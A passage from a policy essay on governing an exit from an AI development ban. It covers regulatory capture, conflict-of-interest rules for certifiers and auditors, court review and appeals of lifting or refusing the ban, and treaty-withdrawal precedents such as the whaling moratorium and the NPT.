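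Campaigners who won the ban would owe some of their donations and public standing to it, and a government safety institute might owe part of its budget to it. Auditors earn little under an absolute ban or after a general repeal, so they do best if the ban ends slowly, with many reviews. But people in all these jobs can move to a developer for a much higher salary, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the industry.

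A state whose companies lead the field loses some of that advantage under a ban, while a state that is behind gains time to catch up. Countries that make advanced chips lose sales.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

In the classic account of capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A rule can be worth a lot of money to a company, which therefore pays for lobbyists and experts, while each consumer loses too little from it to follow the issue. Politicians need votes and money, which the industry can offer in return for favours such as limits on new competitors.

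As evidence, Stigler compared the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, and stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks more directly. An AI certifier would face similar pressure, because a few developers would have billions of dollars at stake in its finding, while the risk would be spread over everyone.

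Contrary to Stigler's theory, Congress later deregulated airlines (1978) and trucking (1980) over the opposition of most airlines and the main trucking association. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), object that scholars often diagnose capture just because an industry liked a decision. They want evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest. By that standard, approving an AI system does not by itself show that a certifier is captured, because the system may be safe.

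Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in 1983 that a rule does best when some supporters back it on moral grounds and others profit from it. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. The theory also fits the 1970s rules that made new coal plants install scrubbers to clean their exhaust. Environmentalists supported the rules, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would have lost customers if plants could have switched to cleaner western coal instead.

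This pattern is easy to find afterwards but hard to test, because almost any rule makes money for someone. Finding it also doesn't show whether the Baptists are right. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms to attack calls for AI regulation, casting AI executives as the bootleggers. His own firm invests in AI companies, so he had an interest too.

### Blame for accidents and blame for delay

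A certifier that nobody has captured may still lean towards keeping the ban if it expects blame only for visible mistakes. Drug regulators have the same incentive. Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that his team was ready to recommend approval after four months. His supervisor, he said, refused to sign because such a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

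In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how much such caution harmed patients. He found that after a 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs worked, the number introduced fell by more than half. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing and delayed drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had seen a similar decline. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

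Later research suggests the FDA is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes its trial. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They calculated that a chance of about 24% to 28% would be better for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal, but that 2.5% was already too high for prostate cancer.

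Patients can also make the harm of delay visible. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and the agency later sped up access to experimental drugs. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that, for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's first reviews were typically shorter than those in Europe or Canada. The agency also approved aducanumab against its advisory committee's advice, which an agency that feared only accidents would be unlikely to do. AI developers are rich and well organised and would constantly remind a certifier of the harm of delay, so the certifier may lean towards false retention less than Peltzman's argument implies.

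### Three sets of rules on conflicts

US criminal law on conflicts of interest concentrates on money. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code forbids federal officials to work on a matter in which they, their spouse, their minor child, their employer or any company with which they are negotiating for a job has a financial interest. Outside experts on the FDA's drug committees fall under this law and must report their investments, grants and contracts to the agency before a meeting. The Justice Department prosecutes violators, who face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if they acted wilfully. The FDA can waive the prohibition if its need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict, and it publishes these waivers.

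Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of almost 1,400 members of FDA advisory committees. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, while those with ties to several competing companies were not. An AI certifier reviewing one company's system should therefore worry most about members tied to that company alone. Ties to several developers would matter more in a vote on general repeal, because all of those developers might gain from it.

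The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, requires its authors and officers to declare financial, professional and other interests. A current interest disqualifies them if it could significantly impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. The IPCC can make an exception for a person whose contribution is unique, but it must disclose the exception. Its own committees and working-group leaders enforce the policy, which carries no criminal penalties. The IPCC treats a strongly held opinion as bias rather than a conflict of interest, and deals with bias by balancing the views on each team.

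The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel that can warn regulators about dangerous general-purpose models. The European Commission selects the members, and its AI Office manages any conflicts. Members must be independent of every AI provider and must publish a declaration of interests, whereas FDA committee members mostly report theirs in confidence. The European rules are also stricter than the American law because they have no published waiver for an expert whom the Commission badly needs.

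### Who hires the AI auditors

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law that requires outside audits of large AI developers. It covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini.

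According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit checks compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Each developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could report that a company complied fully even if its framework was weak.

California's governor signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. It requires anyone who conducts AI audits needed for compliance with state law to register from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work or audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at the same company in the past 12 months. They may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but they can accept one the day after they finish. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months.

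Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risk. The final text doesn't require any developer to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Early drafts would have given developers a defence in court if a designated body had certified their model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Dropping the defence was wise because it would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

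| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer, but not according to the result | Usually the audited company | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result |
| Who appoints? | The developer | Usually the audited company | The company, from bodies the state has designated |
| Who can dismiss? | The developer can hire someone else the next year | The company; the state can also remove an auditor from the register | The company; the state can also suspend or end a designation |
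| Who sees the result? | State officials and the public receive a summary and a redacted report | The audited company receives the report | No duty to publish assessments; the body reports yearly on its methods and funding |

Illinois's publication rule, which the technology vendor Carahsoft summarises, gives the public the most information. But all three laws let the company choose its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

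In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, and many of these auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a two-year experiment. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. An AI certifier could easily copy the random assignment and the central fund, but it would have more trouble rechecking a judgement about safety than an emissions measurement.

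Developers could pay into a fund for the certifier through a levy based on their size or computing power, regardless of what the certifier decides about them. The levy should continue after the ban ends. Otherwise, the certifier's staff would lose their budget by finding that the ban may end.

These laws draw support for both moral and commercial reasons. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic funder, supported both California bills. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, backed AB 1405 (Werner 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). In Illinois, AI companies supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The audits apply only to large developers, so they would not burden smaller rivals, which is the motive Stigler might suspect. The companies may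 have preferred this law to a stricter one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI wants the approach shared by Illinois, California and New York to become a national standard in practice.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Unless a contract or a law prevents it, a company could end the access of an auditor or evaluator whose conclusions it disliked. Amodei's legislative outline would legally require auditors with employee-like access.

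Embedded evaluators can watch how a company behaves between formal tests, which an annual auditor would miss. But they depend on the company for daily access, and they may start to see its problems the way its employees do. Evaluators who only visit can become dependent too. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. A certifier should hire the evaluators itself, pay for the computing they need, and have sole power to dismiss them or redact their reports.

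### Trump v. Slaughter and an independent American certifier

The certifier's members also need some protection from dismissal, and a recent ruling makes this difficult in the United States. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the FTC because keeping them was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". The law allowed him to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

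On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down FTC members' protection from being fired at will. The ruling overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld that protection. The majority reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. It added that agencies free of the president often end up answering to Congress instead. *A President Unbound*, an article in the California Law Review, criticizes the ruling and notes that in 1988 the Court had accepted that a power to fire commissioners at will would threaten their independence.

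A department that could lift an AI ban, write rules and punish violators would almost certainly be exercising executive power. The president could then fire its leaders the day before a vote, even if they had fixed terms. Presidents might use this power to remove leaders who disagreed with them, whether they wanted to lift the ban or keep it.

The Court left some room for independence, because it did not rule on bodies that exercise no executive power and, as Mayer Brown (2026) points out, declined to define the limits of that power. Congress might be able to protect the independence of a panel that only finds facts and reports to Congress, which would then vote on whether to end the ban. If a positive finding ended the ban automatically, a court would be more likely to treat the panel as part of the executive.

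Congress could also make dismissals less useful without forbidding them. For example, a statute could suspend an application when the president fires a panel member, until the Senate confirms a replacement. A president who wanted the ban lifted would then gain little by firing doubters, although one who wanted to keep it could fire members to stall the application. Courts might find that the rule interfered too much with the president's power.

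### Finding people who can judge

Most people who can judge a frontier AI system have worked for a developer or taken a public position on the risk. For instance, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Excluding all of them would leave a panel that relied on the developer to explain its own system. A certifier should follow the IPCC in distinguishing financial interests from opinions, and exclude people with a current financial interest, including unsold shares in a developer, but not people with strong views.

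One way to handle panel members' opinions is to balance them. Suppose a nine-member panel has three people who favour lifting the ban, three who oppose it and three who are undecided. Under a simple majority, the undecided members decide the outcome. If a positive finding needs seven votes, the three opponents can block it whatever the evidence. Balance therefore works badly with a high voting threshold unless members are willing to change their minds, and those chosen to represent a side may feel obliged to vote with it.

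Random selection from a qualified pool stops a government from choosing members for their expected votes. But whoever defines "qualified" still influences who can be selected, and a small panel may not reflect the pool. If 60% of the pool once worked for developers, a random panel of nine has about a 23% chance of including at least seven of them, who could meet a seven-vote quota on their own. The certifier could prevent this by drawing former developer employees separately from other candidates and limiting them to four seats.

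Cooling-off periods require people to wait between working for a developer and working for the certifier. A long wait before joining would exclude people who know current training methods, which change quickly. A wait after leaving would deprive the certifier of less knowledge and address a more serious temptation, to favour a future employer. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, were generally tougher if they later left for private law firms, perhaps to show their skill. An AI panel member may have little chance to impress a developer by rejecting its system, so a wait of a year or two before taking a job with a developer seems sensible. The certifier would probably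 have to pay members during that time, or few would agree to serve.

People whom these rules keep off the panel can still serve as paid challengers. A campaigner or a developer's former engineer may know exactly where a safety case is weak, and a challenger doesn't have to be impartial. The certifier should pay challengers a fixed fee, perhaps with a bonus for flaws that others confirm, because paying only for flaws would reward exaggeration. The World Health Organization's cancer agency similarly lets experts with conflicts of interest share what they know as "invited specialists", but excludes them from the final evaluation.

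## Appeals and court review

A panel with no conflicts of interest can still get a finding wrong, and the losing side will want someone else to review it. An appeal can take three forms. In a scientific review, a second body weighs the evidence again and may replace the finding with its own. A procedural review covers only whether the certifier took the required steps, such as hearing the challenger and publishing dissents. A review of legal authority covers whether the law allowed the certifier to make the decision.

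If a certifier followed every rule but misread the results of its shutdown tests, only a new scientific review would correct the mistake. Judges are better suited to checking whether the certifier followed the required procedure and acted within its authority. American courts also check whether an agency's reasons follow from its evidence, but they don't redo the science.

### Why the two appeals differ

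Suppose Congress creates a department that may end the ban once it finds that the exit criteria are met. The department might issue an order lifting the ban or refuse a developer's request to lift it.

An appeal against the lifting order could come too late unless someone suspends the order in the meantime. People have 60 days to challenge an NRC licence in court, for example. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at half speed could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 26 times the threshold in the House bill. With a similar deadline for challenging the lifting order, a developer could train a model and publish its weights before the time to sue ran out, and the model would still exist if the court restored the ban.

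An appeal against a refusal can wait. Delay does harm, but a developer that wins after two years can still build its system.

American courts don't automatically suspend a challenged order. They consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how a suspension would affect others, and what the public interest requires. Opponents of lifting an AI ban could fail on either of the first two points. Courts defer to agencies on difficult science, so a challenger may be unable to show that it will probably win. In a 2008 case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible, so a 2% chance of catastrophe might not be enough.

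Congress could delay any order lifting the ban until the time for appeals has passed and the courts have ruled on any appeal. German administrative law works roughly this way, since a lawsuit normally suspends the order it challenges unless a statute makes an exception. A refusal to lift the ban should stay in force during an appeal, because suspending it would let developers start building.

### Challenging an order that lifts the ban

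Opponents of a decision first have to show that they are entitled to sue. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the state of Texas and Fasken, a local ranching and oil business, challenged a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to store used nuclear fuel in West Texas. The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that neither could sue, because the law lets only a "party" to the licensing proceeding go to court. Texas had commented on the environmental review but had never asked to join the proceeding. Fasken had asked, but the NRC turned it down for failing to show a genuine dispute on a material issue. The Court therefore never decided whether the NRC had the power to issue the licence.

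The broader general law on federal agencies lets any "person" harmed by a decision go to court. If an AI statute copied the nuclear wording instead, the department would largely decide who could challenge it in court, although anyone it excluded could appeal that exclusion, as Fasken did. The statute could avoid this by automatically making the paid challenger a party.

The Constitution requires anyone who sues in federal court to face a concrete injury of their own, and Congress can't remove that requirement. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to relaxed rules on the abortion drug mifepristone, because the doctors who sued neither prescribed nor used it. A citizen who fears general autonomous AI only as much as everyone else does might fail for a similar reason. A company that sells tool AI could more easily show an injury, because it would lose customers if the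 ban ended. The opponent with the best right to sue might therefore be one of Yandle's "bootleggers", a business that profits from the ban.

Opponents' best argument in court would probably be that the department exceeded its authority. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must settle this question before they consider whether the agency's reasons were good. Until 2024, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, they must now exercise independent judgment and may not defer to the agency just because the statute is ambiguous. If the department freed a system from the ban by classifying it as tool AI, a court would decide for itself what the definition meant. Congress can still expressly leave the details of a definition to the department, and probably should, because judges would otherwise have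 to decide what counts as "autonomous".

The department would also have to justify its change of policy. In 1977 regulators required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, which they estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. They cancelled the requirement in 1981, before it took effect, because carmakers planned to fit almost every car with belts that people could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the regulators. According to the opinion on FindLaw, they had never considered requiring airbags alone. They could cancel a safety rule because of serious uncertainty, but they had to explain the evidence and why they were acting before looking for more evidence.

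A department that lifted an AI ban because "the danger is too uncertain" would be vulnerable to a court challenge under *State Farm*, especially if it had ignored an obvious alternative such as licensing one closely supervised system. But the Court refused to demand stronger reasons for cancelling a rule than for adopting one, and four of the nine justices wrote that a new administration may reasonably weigh the same costs and benefits differently. A new president's appointees might therefore lift the ban without new evidence, provided they explained their reasons well.

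Opponents would be least likely to win a challenge to the science itself. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, writes that judicial deference is arguably at its peak on scientific questions. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas v. NRC* (1983). When it licensed reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that nuclear waste would never leak once it was buried and sealed. The agency admitted that water might get in, but it thought this improbable and called the evidence that a suitable site could be found "tentative but favorable". The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. The judges had only to check that the NRC had considered and disclosed the uncertainties and had rationally connected the facts to its choice (opinion on Justia). The Court added that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

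The United States still has no permanent disposal site for spent nuclear fuel. A department could likewise lift an AI ban based on an optimistic forecast and win in court, as long as it disclosed its doubts. Opponents could reply that the NRC's assumption was the least cautious entry in a cautious table and was made for a limited purpose, while the whole case for lifting the ban might depend on a single prediction. A court would not necessarily accept this distinction.

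Judges also can't make up for a weak procedure, because the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* bars courts from requiring more procedure than the law does. If Congress wants a hearing on contested safety claims before the ban ends, it has to write one into the statute.

Opponents who win in court usually only get the agency to reconsider its decision. After *State Farm*, regulators adopted a new rule on airbags and automatic belts, which the U.S. Department of Justice says they phased in from September 1986. The cancelled rule would have applied from September 1982, so the unlawful cancellation gave carmakers four more years without the requirement. Courts sometimes leave a flawed order in force while the agency improves its reasons. An AI statute should prevent this by restoring the ban until the department issues a lawful order.

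### Challenging a refusal

A developer whose application fails can easily show that it is entitled to sue, since it was a party and the refusal costs it money. Its best precedent is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). In 1999, environmental groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, partly because it preferred voluntary programmes and did not want to weaken the president's position in climate negotiations. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that these reasons were unrelated to the statute's question of whether the gases endangered the public.

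If the AI department refused to lift the ban because doing so would upset talks with China, and the statute mentioned only safety, a court would probably tell the department to decide again rather than lift the ban itself. This route can take years. The EPA did not find that greenhouse gases were dangerous until December 2009, ten years after the original request. If the statute put the burden of proof on developers, the department would also have an easy defence. It could say that the evidence was inconclusive, and a court would defer to that judgement under *Baltimore Gas*.

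If the department never answers the application, the developer must instead argue that the law requires an answer. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), conservationists said the government was failing to protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. The Supreme Court unanimously held that judges can order an agency to act only when the law requires it to take a specific step. A developer therefore could not enforce a general duty to "keep the ban under review". If the law required the department to decide each application within 12 months, a court could order it to decide, but not to approve the application.

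Opponents of lifting the ban have a similar problem if the government leaves it in place but stops enforcing it. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally can't review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. So the ban could end in practice without an order that anyone could appeal.

### Precaution in Europe and undeclared bans

European courts also let regulators act before the evidence is complete. In December 1998 the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. The EU's scientific committee had advised that one of them, Pfizer's virginiamycin, posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the European ban. The court held that the EU did not have to prove harm would occur, but could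 not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The EU could reject its committee's advice, but only for reasons of at least equal scientific quality.

That last requirement would be useful in an AI statute. An official who overrode a panel's negative finding, as the FDA's commissioner did with aspartame, would have to answer the panel's evidence in detail and could not simply cite economic benefits.

Pfizer had asked the court to suspend the ban during the case. The court's president refused in 1999 because public health outweighed the company's losses, so the ban stayed in force until the court decided the case three years later. People who think a restriction is too weak have less access to the EU courts. In 2021 the EU's highest court refused to hear a case from families who wanted stricter climate targets, because climate change did not affect them in a way that set them apart from everyone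 else. A developer could therefore probably challenge an EU refusal to lift an AI ban, but an ordinary citizen would struggle to challenge a decision to lift it.

A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel has ruled on a ban that no government had declared. For several years the EU approved no new genetically modified crops, although its law allowed companies to apply. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained in 2003. In 2006, the panel in *EC–Biotech* found that the EU had operated a general moratorium in practice between June 1999 and August 2003, which caused "undue delay". It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The EU argued that the science was still developing and its existing laws were inadequate, but the panel did not accept either as a reason to stop making decisions altogether. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

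The treaty applied in *EC–Biotech* covers food safety and animal and plant health, so it would not normally apply to AI. But an AI treaty could copy its duty to decide without undue delay. That duty would prevent a regulator from keeping a ban forever by never finishing its own rules, as the pause in the American bill would allow. It would not force the regulator to end the ban. The remedy in *EC–Biotech* was also modest, because the EU had begun approving crops again in 2004, more than two years before the panel reported.

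### The case against wide appeal rights

Critics of broad appeal rights object first to the delay. If every lawsuit suspends the lifting order, someone with a weak case can keep the ban in place for years. A deadline for the court would limit this. When Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, it sent all challenges to one court in Washington. The company sued in May 2024, the court ruled that December, and the Supreme Court decided the case in January 2025. Eight months could still be too long if a rival state was about to build a dangerous system, so the court should be able to shorten the suspension in an emergency.

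Opponents can also look for a friendly court. Fasken's appeal against its exclusion failed in Washington in January 2023. The same year, a federal appeals court in New Orleans accepted a different argument, made by Fasken and Texas, and cancelled the licence, disagreeing with the Washington court's earlier reading of the law. The Supreme Court restored the licence almost four years after the NRC had issued it. Congress can prevent such conflicts by giving one court exclusive power over AI appeals, though the choice of court would itself be politically contested.

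The most serious objection to court review is that judges don't understand AI well enough to correct the people who do. Courts respond by deferring to agencies on the science, but agencies then present policy choices as scientific ones because judges are less likely to question those. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this a "science charade" in 1995. Judges could more easily spot it if the legislature had already set the tolerable level of risk.

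A technical appeals panel could decide the scientific questions instead. The constitutional rule on who may sue in court would not bind it, so Congress could let any qualified scientist appeal. The European Chemicals Agency has a board of appeal with both legal and technical members, which can send a decision back or use the agency's own powers to replace it. Appeals to the board automatically suspend the decision, which often delays an order for more safety tests. For AI, the suspension should instead delay the end of the ban. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a senior official must be able to review the decisions of the patent office's appeal judges, because the Senate had not confirmed them. Congress could avoid this obstacle for an American AI panel by having the Senate confirm its members, or by limiting the panel to returning a finding to the certifier.

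### The missing appeal in the draft treaty

No court can review a dispute under a treaty unless governments provide for one. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of breaking the rules can complain to it directly. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate, demand more monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend actions that can include military strikes. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before using force.

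This procedure would not help against a mistaken decision to lift the ban. If Brazil thought the evidence was flawed, it would have to persuade the United States and China that they had just made a mistake. Even an ordinary complaint against either country could fail, because the Council acts by consensus and neither Article III nor Article XI stops a member from blocking a ruling against itself. Scher and colleagues modelled Article XI partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but they left out any referral to the court.

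An advisory opinion from the ICJ would be the easiest option to obtain, because the UN General Assembly can request one by a vote that neither the United States nor China can veto. But the Court can answer only legal questions. It could say whether the technical body may raise the compute thresholds on its own, which the draft answers inconsistently, but not whether a system is safe to build. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and the Court's opinion on climate change took more than two years, from March 2023 to July 2025.

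The International Court of Justice can also give binding judgments between states that have accepted its authority, including in disputes that involve science. Japan went on killing whales in the Antarctic after the whaling moratorium, under an exception for research. Australia sued, and in 2014 the Court held by 12 votes to 4 that the programme was not for scientific research, largely because Japan could not justify the number of whales it planned to kill. The judges could tell, without redoing any biology, that the programme's design didn't fit Japan's reasons for it. Japan stopped that programme, started a new one the following year, and withdrew its consent to further cases of this kind. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general authority, so the AI treaty itself would have to give the Court jurisdiction.

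Arbitration lets governments choose judges with technical knowledge, and the treaty could set a short deadline for a ruling. But it depends on the losing side's cooperation. When the Philippines took China to arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part, and it rejected the 2016 ruling against it. Arbitration also suits a dispute between two governments better than a decision that could endanger everyone.

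A standing technical panel is the only one of these options that could re-examine the science, and it could start immediately because its members would already be in place. Governments would have to prevent vacancies from halting its work, as happened to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. Members could stay in office until replaced, or a lottery among qualified candidates could fill any seat left empty for three months.

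The United States and China would probably refuse to let an appeals panel overrule them. They might accept one that could only suspend a decision to lift the ban for 90 days, publish its objections and require a second vote. The two governments could still lift the ban, but other countries would know the panel's objections before anyone started training general autonomous AI.

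## One state declaring the conditions met

A government that believes the exit criteria are met might not wait for a panel's objections or a second vote. It can end its own ban, and all other countries then share the danger even if they keep theirs.

### Reading the criteria alone

The quietest way for a state to escape a treaty's limits is to stay in the treaty and reinterpret it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed both countries to develop and test space-based defences that used new technologies such as lasers, although American officials had said the opposite for years. The Soviet government and several American allies objected, but the US Congress had more effect because it refused to fund tests that violated the older interpretation. The Reagan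 administration kept its tests within that interpretation, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993. A state whose legislature also wanted to leave an AI ban would lack this check.

A state could also rely on its own certifier and ignore other countries' doubts. Those countries could refuse to accept the certifier's finding, as with the 737 MAX, but refusing would not protect them from a system that escaped.

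### Three exits from the whaling moratorium

The whaling convention lets a government exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium, stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season, and resumed it in 1993. The US Commerce Department cited Norway under a law that allows trade sanctions, but President Clinton decided not to impose any. Norway still kills several hundred minke whales a year. It calculates its limits with the International Whaling Commission's own algorithm but has changed a setting to allow larger catches. A state could likewise run the agreed safety tests on an AI system but lower the pass mark.

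Japan objected too, but it was more exposed to pressure because its boats fished in American waters. The United States threatened to cut Japan's fishing rights, and Japan agreed to withdraw its objection. It then went on hunting whales under the exception for research.

Iceland missed the chance to object to the moratorium on commercial whaling and left the International Whaling Commission in 1992. Ten years later it rejoined with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. The commission had earlier refused this condition, but then readmitted Iceland by a single vote. Many members declared that they rejected the reservation, but Iceland still resumed commercial whaling in 2006. An AI treaty should forbid reservations, because otherwise a state could leave and rejoin on easier terms.

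In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan announced its withdrawal that December and started commercial hunting on 1 July 2019, the day after it left. Other governments complained but imposed no sanctions. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, which was part of what its critics wanted.

None of the three exits ended the moratorium for everyone else. Members could tolerate them because one country's limited hunt doesn't endanger people elsewhere. Other states would have much less reason to tolerate a state that built general autonomous AI.

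### Withdrawal for "supreme interests"

Many arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice and an explanation, but the state itself judges whether its reasons are sufficient.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving almost immediately, because it had already served all but one day of its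 notice a decade earlier.

The IAEA reported the case to the UN Security Council in February. The Council expressed concern but imposed no penalty. Six-country talks began that August and in 2005 produced a promise by North Korea to disarm, which it did not keep. The Council imposed its first major sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. North Korea has since tested five more. The NPT's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

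A great power can leave a treaty with less trouble. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, under a clause much like the NPT's. President Putin called this a mistake, but nobody imposed sanctions on the United States. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself free of START II, which would have cut nuclear warheads but had never entered into force.

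### Cheating without leaving

The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The convention has no inspectors, and complaints go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments understood the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

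A secret AI project could have fewer potential defectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that the people critical to frontier AI development probably number in the hundreds. Their draft therefore offers whistleblowers asylum and relies heavily on keeping track of chips, which are harder to hide than a small research team.

### The unilateralist's curse

A state that leaves may honestly believe its system is safe. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) explain the danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They imagine several people with the same goals, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each person acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Even if most correctly decide against it, the action happens if one of them is too optimistic.

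If n states each have an independent probability p of misjudging an unsafe system as safe, the chance that at least one does follows the same formula as for repeated applications:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For ten states with a 5% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For thirty states it is 79%.

The table shows how the result changes if several of the ten states must agree before any of them may proceed. It assumes that each state recognises a safe system 80% of the time.

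| Approvals needed | Unsafe system goes ahead | Safe system goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.2% | Nearly 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.0003% | 97% |
| 10 of 10 | Practically 0% | 11% |

If any state can veto the end of the ban, the ban continues until the most pessimistic state agrees to end it. If each state with a veto independently had a 20% chance of rejecting a safe system, ten vetoes would block that system 89% of the time, and two, as in the MIRI draft, would block it 36% of the time. A state could also withhold its approval to win concessions on something else.

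As with votes on a panel, requiring more approvals helps only if the states' mistakes are independent. States also have different interests, unlike the people in the model. A state that expects to dominate the new technology has an incentive to believe its system is safe.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to the group's judgement and not act on their own estimate alone. A government that is alone in thinking a system safe should ask what evidence led the others to disagree. But if it thinks they are refusing to agree only to hold it back, it will learn little about the system's safety from their refusal.

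### How the MIRI draft treats a departing state

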